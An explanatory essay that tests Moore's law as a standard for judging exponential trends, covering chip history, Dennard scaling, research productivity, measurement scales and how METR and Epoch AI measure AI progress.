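# Moore's law as a standard for judging exponential trends in software and AI

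## What Moore's law says and what has happened to it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, at little added cost. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a factory makes many transistors and the wiring between them in one process. Computers do arithmetic and logic by opening and closing these switches, so a chip with more of them can do more work. The doubling went on for about half a century, and people now often compare fast progress elsewhere in computing to it. The value of a claim that algorithms or AI systems improve "faster than Moore's law" depends on what the law measures and how well it held.

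### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

The magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) based the forecast on the cost per component. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one by spreading the price of the silicon and package over more of them, but it also raises the chance of a defect. Beyond some number of components, the factory discards so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

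Moore based his forecast on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the first was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had in the laboratory but had not yet put on sale. Doubling one component every year for sixteen years from 1959 gives 2^16, or 65,536, which is the number he forecast.

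Moore's earlier prediction proved nearly right. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, for a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, which meant squeezing out the wasted space between components. Moore thought the cleverness was almost used up, with at most another factor of four to come, so he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

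The reasoning is easier to follow in doublings, because they can be added. Chip size contributed 4.3 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.7, for a total of 16 in sixteen years. Moore rounded the share due to cleverness up to half, and removing half the doublings lengthens the doubling time from one year to two. Without the rounding, removing cleverness leaves 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. Koomey (2010) reports a measured doubling time of about 1.8 years for 1971 to 2006, though that period includes the last few years of the faster pace.

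Moore got the timing of the slowdown wrong. In 1975 he allowed for five more years of rapid growth because Intel was developing a very dense type of memory, and the last point on his chart that year was one of these devices. But stray radiation from the packaging turned out to erase their contents. Intel dropped the line after one product, and growth slowed immediately.

### Reading a doubling time

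Moore drew his curve on a logarithmic axis, as most people who chart such trends do. On this axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32,768 to 65,536. Anything that doubles at regular intervals becomes a straight line, and a steeper line means faster doubling. The axis can also make a large claim look small. Moore admitted in 2006 that it had made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand. He also enjoyed recalling that his 1975 remarks about the growth of wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, implied a disc 57 inches across by 2000, when the industry was using 12-inch ones.

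To turn a doubling time into yearly growth, let T be the doubling time in months. A year then contains 12/T doublings, and

annual factor = 2^(12/T).

With T = 24, the exponent is one half, so the quantity grows by a factor of 1.41, or 41 percent, each year. In ten years it doubles five times, reaching 2^5 = 32 times its starting value. Solving the formula for T gives T = 12 / log₂(annual factor).

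Small changes in T make a large difference over a decade. Many people quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months, which gives a factor of about 100 over ten years, while 24 months gives 32. In a 1997 interview (*Gordon E. Moore*, Scientific American), Moore denied ever having said 18 months. He told Engineer Live that the figure probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was describing computing power. If the number of transistors doubles every 24 months and each transistor also gets faster, computer performance doubles sooner. The 18-month figure also has some basis for transistors, since Moore remarked in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended* that their number did double that fast for a while.

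### Count, cost and speed

House's figure and Moore's describe different things. Popular accounts often conflate the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of each transistor, and how fast it switches.

Moore plotted the number of transistors on a chip but cared mostly about the cost of each one. Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of the count with only a minimal rise in cost. By Moore's account in 2006, the industry had sold finished silicon at a nearly constant price per unit of area, about a billion dollars an acre, for as long as he had worked in it. At a constant price per area, fitting twice as many transistors into the same space halves the cost of each one.

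Speed depended on a separate piece of physics. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when a designer shrinks every dimension of a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) goes through the sums for a typical generation, in which lengths shrink by a factor of 1.4:

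- Each switch takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each switch works 1.4 times faster.
- The energy for one switching operation depends on the capacitance (the charge the circuit holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. The first falls by 1.4 and the second by 1.4², so the energy falls by 1.4³, or about 2.7.

While Dennard scaling lasted, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors in the same area as the one before, and each transistor switched 1.4 times as often, using 1/2.7 of the energy each time. Chips therefore became denser and faster without using more power or giving off more heat per square millimetre. Engineers only ever approached this ideal. Real chips ran hotter over the years, partly because manufacturers held the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

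Dennard scaling ended because the voltage could not keep falling. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the floor near 1 volt. Below that, a transistor no longer switches off cleanly, and current leaks through it when it should be idle. The insulating layer inside the transistor had also become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it. Moore described it in 2006 as a couple of molecules thick. With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by another factor of 1.4, with the usual rise in speed, doubles the heat per square millimetre. Even with no rise in speed, the heat increases by a factor of 1.4. Most accounts date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2005, and clock speeds, the rate at which a processor steps through its operations, levelled off at about the same time. Chipmakers went on adding transistors and used them to put several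 processors on one chip.

Gains in computing's energy efficiency slowed after 2000. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, and his colleagues had found that the number of computations a machine could do per joule had doubled every 1.57 years since the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s. Koomey reanalyzed the data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, which he attributed to the end of Dennard scaling. In *Electronic Design*, he and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD described the change as a drop from a 100-fold gain per decade to a 16-fold one. They had rounded the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years; the unrounded times give gains of 83-fold and 14-fold.

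Later measurements agree with the slower rate. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, a study of supercomputers from 2008 to 2023, reports that efficiency doubled every 2.29 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, doubling about every 2.4 years. All of these figures are for machines at full load. For AMD laptops in ordinary use, Koomey and Naffziger found a doubling every 1.7 years, because designers had become much better at switching off idle components, which helps laptops a great deal but barely helps busy data centres.

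### Chips in 2026

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* described Moore's law in October 2026 as slowed, Dennard scaling as finished and Koomey's trend as flagging. The evidence of a slowdown is clear at least for density. According to DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*, a Turkish report on the plans of the Belgian research centre imec, logic circuit density grew by about 50 percent a year from 1998 to 2010 and has grown markedly more slowly since. Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете* recounts that Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, conceded at the end of 2023 that the industry was doubling closer to every three years.

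Manufacturers still name each generation, or node, after a length such as 3 or 2 nanometres, but the names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production of its 2-nanometre node in late 2025. The new chips run 10 to 15 percent faster than the previous generation at the same power, compared with the 40 percent that Dennard's rule would have given.

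Imec expects most further gains in density to come from changes other than shrinking. Finer wiring should increase density by a factor of about 3.2, less than two doublings, and any gain beyond that has to come from stacking transistors on top of one another and from more compact circuit design. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, likewise reports that density depends increasingly on the size of the cells, the small standard blocks from which designers assemble a chip.

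Sources disagree about the cost per transistor. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that manufacturing a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5-nanometre node and will cost about $11 at its coming 1.6-nanometre node, after a period of little change. The estimate comes from a consultancy's private model, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction than in the level. Defects affect very large chips most, so the figures may be better for smaller ones. The cost also depends heavily on the price of a wafer. Design & Reuse reported about $20,000 at 3 nanometres and $30,000 or more at 2, and concluded that the cost per transistor would rise at a major node for the first time. PhoneArena relayed a later report of an increase of only 10 to 20 percent, and TrendForce relayed a view that the cost of each chip at 2 nanometres stays competitive.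 If the wafer price rises by more than the density does, each transistor costs more, even before counting defects. A 50 percent price rise would very probably exceed the gain in density, while a 10 percent rise might not. With either increase, the steep fall in cost that Moore described has stopped at the leading edge.

Yet the chips that train and run AI systems have kept getting cheaper for the work they do. Epoch AI, an AI research group, calculates that performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3. The series covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. It was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also takes performance from specification sheets,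 and real workloads can get much less. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain per dollar. Over the nine years between the two chips, that gain also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years, which supports the shorter series' average.

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on which quantity you measure. The number of transistors on a chip is still rising, but more slowly than before. The cost of each transistor has stopped falling or begun to rise. For AI chips, performance per dollar is growing about as fast as transistor counts did in the law's best decades. If transistors are no longer getting cheaper, that growth has to come largely from how designers use them, for instance by devoting more of the chip to the arithmetic that neural networks need.

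### Faster curves

Trends outside hardware can look much steeper than Moore's law. In April 2026, the Indian Express compared Moore's law with a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. On that chart, the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7)). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI models falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the upper figure, the price halves about every 3.6 months.

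| Quantity | Doubling time (months) | Factor per year | Factor over ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, Moore's 1975 forecast | 24 | 1.41 | 32 |
| Computations per joule, to 2000 | 18.8 | 1.56 | 83 |
| Computations per joule, after 2000 | 31.2 | 1.31 | 14 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 21 | 1.49 | 54 |
| Length of task AI systems can complete | 7 | 3.3 | about 145,000 |
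| Test performance per dollar, fastest estimate | 3.6 | 10 | about 10 billion |

Neither of the last two series is ten years old, so the figures in their final column are calculated rather than observed. Some researchers think software and AI have trends at least as good as Moore's law, while others think the comparison makes those trends look better than they are.

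## Setting the standard, and whether Moore's law meets it

Judging whether a software trend is as good as Moore's law requires knowing what made Moore's law good. It was unusual because a planner in 1975 could use the transistor count to make sensible guesses about 1995. Its speed also mattered, but many things double quickly for a year or two. Six features of the hardware record explain most of its usefulness for planning, and each gives a test for other trends.

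1. The quantity is countable. Two engineers who count the transistors on a chip get the same number. Without such a quantity, nobody can say later whether a forecast came true.
2. Someone named the indicator before anyone knew the outcome. A person who chooses afterwards can look through dozens of indicators and keep the one that rose fastest, which is poor evidence about the next ten years.
3. The rate held steady over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A short stretch of almost any growth curve looks exponential, including one that is about to flatten.
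4. Rising spending does not explain the gain. If it does, a forecast of progress is really a forecast of budgets, and budgets have limits.
5. The benefit reaches most programs without anyone rewriting them. An improvement that helps one kind of task, or that helps only after a rewrite, matters less than its headline rate suggests.
6. The gains compound, meaning that each improvement multiplies the earlier ones. Gains that merely add up fall behind any exponential sooner or later.

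### What people were counting

Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law never described the chip industry accurately. Part of his argument is that its definition kept changing. In 1965 Moore forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips available, and in 1979 he called the curve a limit, as most of Intel's own chips were ten to a thousand times below it. Other people then extended the law to the processing power of a chip, the power of a whole computer and the price of that power, usually with a doubling time of 18 months.

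Tuomi also disputes the success of the 1965 forecast. The case for that success depends on Moore's last data point, a short-lived Intel memory device that stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted the device at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel's 8080 processor, by comparison, had 4,500 transistors. With 32,000 components, the factor that Moore attributed to cleverness in his explanation of the trend would be 50 instead of 100.

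Mollick (2006) gives a similar history and describes Moore's law as several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. In the late 1970s the law was measured by memory chips, whose repeating cells are easy to pack tightly. Processors later returned to the charts, sometimes with speed in place of transistor count. Mollick also noticed that Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that few products of those years came near the limit, which is a fair reason to leave them off a chart of the limit. But when Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in 1977, he used a label that dropped the restriction to complex circuits, and readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth.

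A chip's date on a chart can be the year it went on sale or the year it reached its lowest cost. The 16-kilobit memory chip was on sale in 1976, but Tuomi estimates from shipments that it may have reached its lowest cost around 1983. If the trend doubles every two years, moving a point by seven years changes its position relative to the trend by a factor of about 11. Most charts don't state which date they use.

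The versions of the law about computing power and price have a worse problem, because people cannot simply count either one. A speed in millions of instructions per second means little unless one knows how much data each instruction handles. Standard test programs were meant to help, but manufacturers learned to tune their compilers (the software that turns a program into machine code) to the tests, and the organization behind one leading set of tests had to revise it in 1992.

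Computer prices have to be adjusted for quality, and the result depends heavily on the method. Tuomi cites estimates that the adjusted price of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. He converts these into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, and concludes that prices never halved every 18 months. But he has calculated how long a quantity growing at these rates would take to double. A price that falls by 41 percent a year keeps 59 percent of its value each year, so it halves in about 16 months. The correct halving times are 42, 20 and 16 months, so by this estimate prices in the late 1990s fell faster than the 18-month halving in the popular version of the law. Tuomi also cites a rival estimate of 17 percent a year for almost the same period, which gives a halving time of 45 months. The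 gap between the estimates supports his broader point that there was no agreed measure of the price of computing.

A transistor count also doesn't determine a price by itself. Flamm (2004) points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that a chip with four times as many components could be much larger and cost more per component. If the area of a component halves every three years and silicon costs the same per unit of area, the cost per component falls by 21 percent a year. Quality-adjusted prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by about 30 percent a year between 1974 and 1995.

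### How steady the rate was

Tuomi plotted every Intel processor up to the late 1990s and found that the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Some of the later growth came from moving memory onto the processor chip. This raised the transistor count of one Celeron processor from 7.5 million in June 1998 to 19 million in a version released a couple of months later.

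The best reply to Tuomi is that his own end points fit the two-year doubling Moore published in 1975. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months. Starting from the 1971 chip, the two-year rule gives 52 million, about a quarter too high after the count had grown more than 10,000-fold. The popular 18-month rule gives about 1.5 billion, or 35 times the actual count, so Tuomi is right about that version. He is also right that growth was uneven. But his chart mixes cheap models with the best ones, so it gives a fair picture of what Intel sold but is a poor test of a curve that Moore had described as a limit.

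Later data support the long-run average. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months after the early 1970s. Density, the number per square millimetre, doubled more slowly, every 17 months and then every 33, because chip area was also doubling every 8.3 years. In the later period, density contributed 0.36 doublings per year and area 0.12, which add up to 0.48, or one doubling every 25 months. About a quarter of the later growth in transistor counts therefore came from larger chips.

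Burg and Ausubel also found that density grew in waves, rising at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changing for three or more. Two S-shaped curves fitted the data better than two exponentials, on a measure that penalizes needless complexity. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, prefers a single curve that bends gradually below the exponential. Either way, the steady rate appears only over decades. Someone with five years of density data could have measured a rate far above the average or close to zero, and many of the AI trends compared with Moore's law don't span much more than that.

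### A forecast that became a schedule

A steady curve is less impressive as a natural regularity if the people producing it were aiming for it. The chip industry wrote down its targets from the early 1990s. *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) describes how hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked out the requirements for future generations of chips. Their table set a feature size of 0.5 micrometres for 1992, 0.35 for 1995, 0.25 for 1998 and 0.18 for 2001. Each step reduces the feature size by the usual factor of about 1.4.

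Many companies supply the new lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), materials and processes that each generation of chips needs. With a shared roadmap, each supplier can see when its part has to be ready and which missing piece could hold up all the others. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, traces the roadmaps to SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chipmakers and the Defense Department paid for jointly. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to cut the interval between generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years, but the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year pace. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the roadmap became international in 1998, when the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, and continued until 2016.

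Competition authorities would normally scrutinize companies that agree on the timing of new products, but a US law of the 1980s gave registered research consortia limited immunity. Repeated calls to slow down so that companies could earn more from each generation failed, because no company could risk slowing down when its rivals might not.

The pace quickened after the industry decided to quicken it, which suggests that the target mattered. Flamm acknowledges that competition was intensifying around the world at the same time, so the roadmap can't explain all of the speedup. Tuomi doubts that Moore's law drove the industry at all. He credits a series of products, from calculators to the personal computer and the internet, that kept creating demand for chips. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a roadmap can set the date of the next generation of chips but chipmakers still need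 customers for it.

A shared target makes a trend more predictable for as long as companies keep to it, but it also makes the trend a poor model for fields that have no such schedule. A software trend that nobody coordinates has one less reason to continue at the same rate. Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated the pace of new manufacturing technology in such detail.

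### How much research each doubling took

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth in transistor counts with the research behind it. They defined

research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip ÷ effective number of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues used a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, which is the continuous rate for a two-year doubling (ln 2 ÷ 2). The same doubling is a 41 percent increase from one year to the next. For the other half of the ratio, their 2017 working paper added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, adjusted it to leave out unrelated research, and divided it by the average income of highly educated workers to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Dividing by income keeps a general rise in pay from looking like a rise in research.

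Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the calculation assumes that the doubling time stayed constant. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. If researchers had remained as productive as they were in 1971, the larger workforce would have doubled the transistor count every 1.3 months. Productivity fell even further if the doubling had slowed by 2014.

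The size of the rise depends on whose research one includes. The narrowest industry-wide measure, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives a factor of 8, and a broader one gives 26. Counting only Intel and AMD gives 352, but that mostly reflects how small they were at the start. Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. Larger teams may also duplicate one another's work. Halving the growth rate of effort to allow for this, which Bloom and colleagues consider extreme, still leaves a fourfold rise. The bigger risk is missing research from the early years, which could seriously exaggerate the rise. They tried to avoid this by including companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild.

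Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the result shouldn't surprise anyone. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling has to add another 32 million times the original density, so we shouldn't expect it to take as few people as the first. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, since they say a more accurate title might ask whether exponential *growth* is getting harder to achieve. But a comparison with Moore's law is about exponential growth, and sustaining that growth took more and more people.

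So steady exponential growth in output can depend on exponential growth in input. Research effort doubled about every ten years and transistor counts every two, so each doubling of the count took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. If the difficulty depends only on how far the count has already risen, then with effort held at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken 14 percent longer than the last: 2 years, then 2.3, then 2.6, and so on. By 2014 the count would have doubled about ten times instead of twenty-one. It would still have grown a thousandfold, but its curve on a logarithmic axis would have steadily flattened.

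Overlooking the growth in research effort behind Moore's law can distort arguments about AI. Harris's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad describes one case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that roughly constant design effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If that were true, AI systems that added to the design effort would speed up progress, and the improved systems would speed it up again. Thorstad replied that this effort had been rising all along. His reply removes one piece of evidence for runaway improvement but doesn't rule it out. The returns to software research have to be measured separately.

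Improvements in chips compounded in two ways. Their effects multiplied, as in Moore's 1975 breakdown, and better computers helped engineers design the next chips. But by the same figures, research productivity still fell, so the help from better computers was too small to offset the growing difficulty of improving chips.

### Which programs ran faster

Until about 2005, most programs got faster when their users bought a new computer. Zhang estimates that in a typical generation, Dennard scaling raised the clock speed by about 40 percent, and the extra transistors let the processor do about 41 percent more work per clock cycle. Together, these gains roughly doubled performance. Over the twenty years before 2005, processor performance rose about a thousandfold, and programmers could get most of that gain without changing their code.

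Users did not always notice that processors were faster, because software companies had used the extra speed to run more software. Tuomi quotes Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer under Windows 95 on a 196-megahertz Pentium than under an older version of Windows on a 60-megahertz machine.

A program benefits from the extra processors, or cores, of later chips only if it can divide up its work. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n cores, then

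speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If a tenth of a program's work must run in sequence, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast as one core would, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Achieving these speedups usually requires rewriting the program, and some problems can hardly be divided among cores at all.

### Why hardware is the exception

A trend can fall short of Moore's law and still be fast. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) responded to managers who wanted the cost of software to drop as quickly as the cost of hardware. He argued that hardware's progress was unusually fast, not that software's was unusually slow. Computers had improved a millionfold in performance for their price in thirty years, which is twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. He wrote that no other technology in history had done that, and he attributed it to a change in manufacturing,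 from assembling computers out of parts to making them in a continuous process.

Brooks did not expect software to follow. He divided the difficulties of programming into "accidental" ones, which come from tools such as awkward languages and slow machines, and "essential" ones, which come from working out what a program should do and how its many parts fit together. The big improvements of the past had removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages, which spare programmers from writing out machine instructions, had made them at least five times as productive, but that gain could be made only once. If accidental work takes up a fraction a of the effort, eliminating all of it raises productivity by a factor of 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain therefore requires accidental work to be nine-tenths of the effort, and Brooks doubted that so much of it was left.

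Brooks's argument concerns how much reliable software a programmer can produce. It does not apply to the trends most often compared with Moore's law, which are the speed of algorithms and the compute that a neural network needs. It is also dated, since he had in mind the rule-based AI of the 1980s and not systems that can write whole programs. His point about hardware holds up better. If hardware is the exception, software's failure to keep up with it is little evidence that software is improving slowly. An algorithm whose efficiency doubled every four years would fall behind Moore's law but still improve about thirtyfold in twenty years.

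Moore's law itself gets mixed marks:

| Test | Hardware record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countable quantity | Engineers can count transistors; they have no agreed measure of computing power or quality-adjusted price | Passes for the count only |
| Indicator named in advance | Moore published the two-year doubling in 1975, but the choice of chips shifted before and after | Passes with reservations |
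| Steady rate over many orders of magnitude | One doubling every 24.5 months from 1971 to 2000, with density growing in waves; slower in recent years | Passes over decades, not over a few years |
| Gain not explained by rising spending | Research effort rose about 18-fold from 1971 to 2014; flat effort might have given half as many doublings | Fails |
| Benefit without rewriting | Most programs sped up on new chips until clock speeds levelled off | Passes until about 2005 |
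| Gains that compound | Separate improvements multiplied, but each doubling took more research than the last | Passes for multiplying, not for speeding up later gains |

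## Choosing a quantity whose doublings mean something

Doubling a chip's transistor count means the same thing whether the chip starts with a thousand transistors or a billion. Few measures of software or AI have this property, and without it, calling a trend "exponential" is meaningless. If a series rises every year, you can change the shape of its chart without changing the order in which it ranks the systems. The series never has the same value twice, so you can replace each value with the number of years the series took to reach it, which gives a straight line. Replacing each of those numbers x with 2^x gives an exponential that doubles every year, while using 1 − 2^(−x) instead makes progress seem to stall just below 1.

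How much relabelling a measure allows depends on its type of scale. An ordinal scale fixes only the order, so any relabelling that preserves the order is equally valid, and the shape of the curve means nothing. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps are equal differences, but the zero is a convention. A straight line stays straight if you move the zero or change the unit, so you can ask whether progress is speeding up, but not how often it doubles. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit it is a rise from 50 to 68. A ratio scale has a true zero, and only the unit is arbitrary. A doubling in seconds is also a doubling in hours, so a doubling time makes sense. Transistor counts, dollars and joules are all on ratio scales.

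### One chess program, three curves

Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. The Elo system predicts a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win, from the difference between their ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400)).

The odds are the expected score divided by the opponent's expected score, which works out to 10^(lead/400). A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. It takes about 120 points to double them. Imagine a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year:

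| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds double every 2.4 years, and the expected score flattens out. Someone can therefore use accurate numbers to show either explosive progress, by plotting the odds, or stagnation, by plotting the score.

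Chess ratings are on an interval scale. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2800 is not twice as good as one rated 1400. The odds of winning are on a ratio scale, so doubling them has a definite meaning to someone placing a bet. But an indicator can have well-defined doublings and still not measure what people want to know. Doubling a player's odds of winning doesn't double their skill at chess. A computer can beat a human thousands of times in a row mostly because it never blunders.

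### Costs, scores and indices

The safest indicators measure how many seconds, dollars or FLOP a fixed task takes. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, measured the falling price of reaching a given test score. These quantities all have a true zero, so halving the number means the task takes half as much time, money or computation.

The weakness of tracking the price of a fixed task is that tasks become outdated. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* notes that models had largely mastered the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, and that it would make little sense to give most modern tests to those early models. A price series for an old task therefore ends up tracking something few people still need, while a series for a new task can't go back far because older systems couldn't do it at any price.

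Test scores have a ceiling, so they can't grow exponentially for long. A model that scores 10 percent and doubles its score each year would reach 80 percent after three years and need 160 percent after four. Growth has to slow near the top, even if the technology is improving as fast as ever. Switching to the error rate restores the doublings, since going from 90 to 95 percent halves the errors, but the same change raises the number of correct answers by less than 6 percent. When scores get close to the maximum, researchers write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no way to draw a long trend line.

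Composite indices try to join the tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI fits all three at once to the results of many models on many benchmarks. The formula is close to Elo's, with benchmarks as the opponents, but α makes an important difference. In chess, 400 points multiply the odds by ten against any opponent. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^(10α), which varies from one benchmark to the next, so there is no number of points that counts as a doubling.

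Epoch AI also chose the ECI's zero and unit, so a percentage growth rate for the index is meaningless. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and 150 on a later one. Epoch AI estimated that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on the early scale. On the current scale, it finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year.

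Even treating equal steps on the ECI as equal gains requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models. The ECI is useful for ranking models and, if one accepts the assumption, for detecting a change in the pace of progress.

### How METR turns test results into hours

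METR's time horizon avoids an arbitrary unit by measuring the difficulty of tasks in human working time. Its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most are self-contained problems whose solutions a computer can check. To cover models from GPT-2 onwards, METR combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts, the easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while the hardest gives experts a full eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

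1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to slow attempts. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Where it has no reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
2. It runs the AI system on each task six times and records the successes. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
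3. It fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve in the Elo and ECI formulas, to the chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the system's time horizon.

If t is the length of a task and h is the horizon, the fitted curve amounts to

odds of success = (h/t)^β,

where β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the odds are even. Suppose that β is 1 and the horizon is two hours. The system then has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task, 67 percent on a one-hour task and 33 percent on a four-hour task.

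The 50 percent success rate used to define a time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. When AI systems succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

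The method needs some tasks that the system fails, and METR is running short of them. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were few left that could show its limit.

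### Does the method create the exponential?

Taking the logarithm of METR's formula gives

log(odds) = β(log h − log t).

This has the same form as Elo's. The logarithm of the horizon is the AI system's rating, and the logarithm of the task's length is the task's rating. If a system's rating rises by the same amount each year, its horizon grows exponentially, just as the chess program's odds did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the ECI with the logarithm of the horizon and finds evidence of acceleration in both. The gently rising line on the ECI chart and the steep curve on the horizon chart show largely the same trend on different scales.

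Critics therefore suspect that the exponential comes from the method. OpenAI's o3 scored about 66 percent on METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75 percent. The nine-point gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 becomes a roughly threefold difference in time horizon because the lengths of METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would hold 7.5 percent of them, so every 7.5 points of score would double the horizon. In METR's results a doubling takes about 6 points. A sceptic could plot the raw scores and conclude that months of heavy investment raised them by only nine points.

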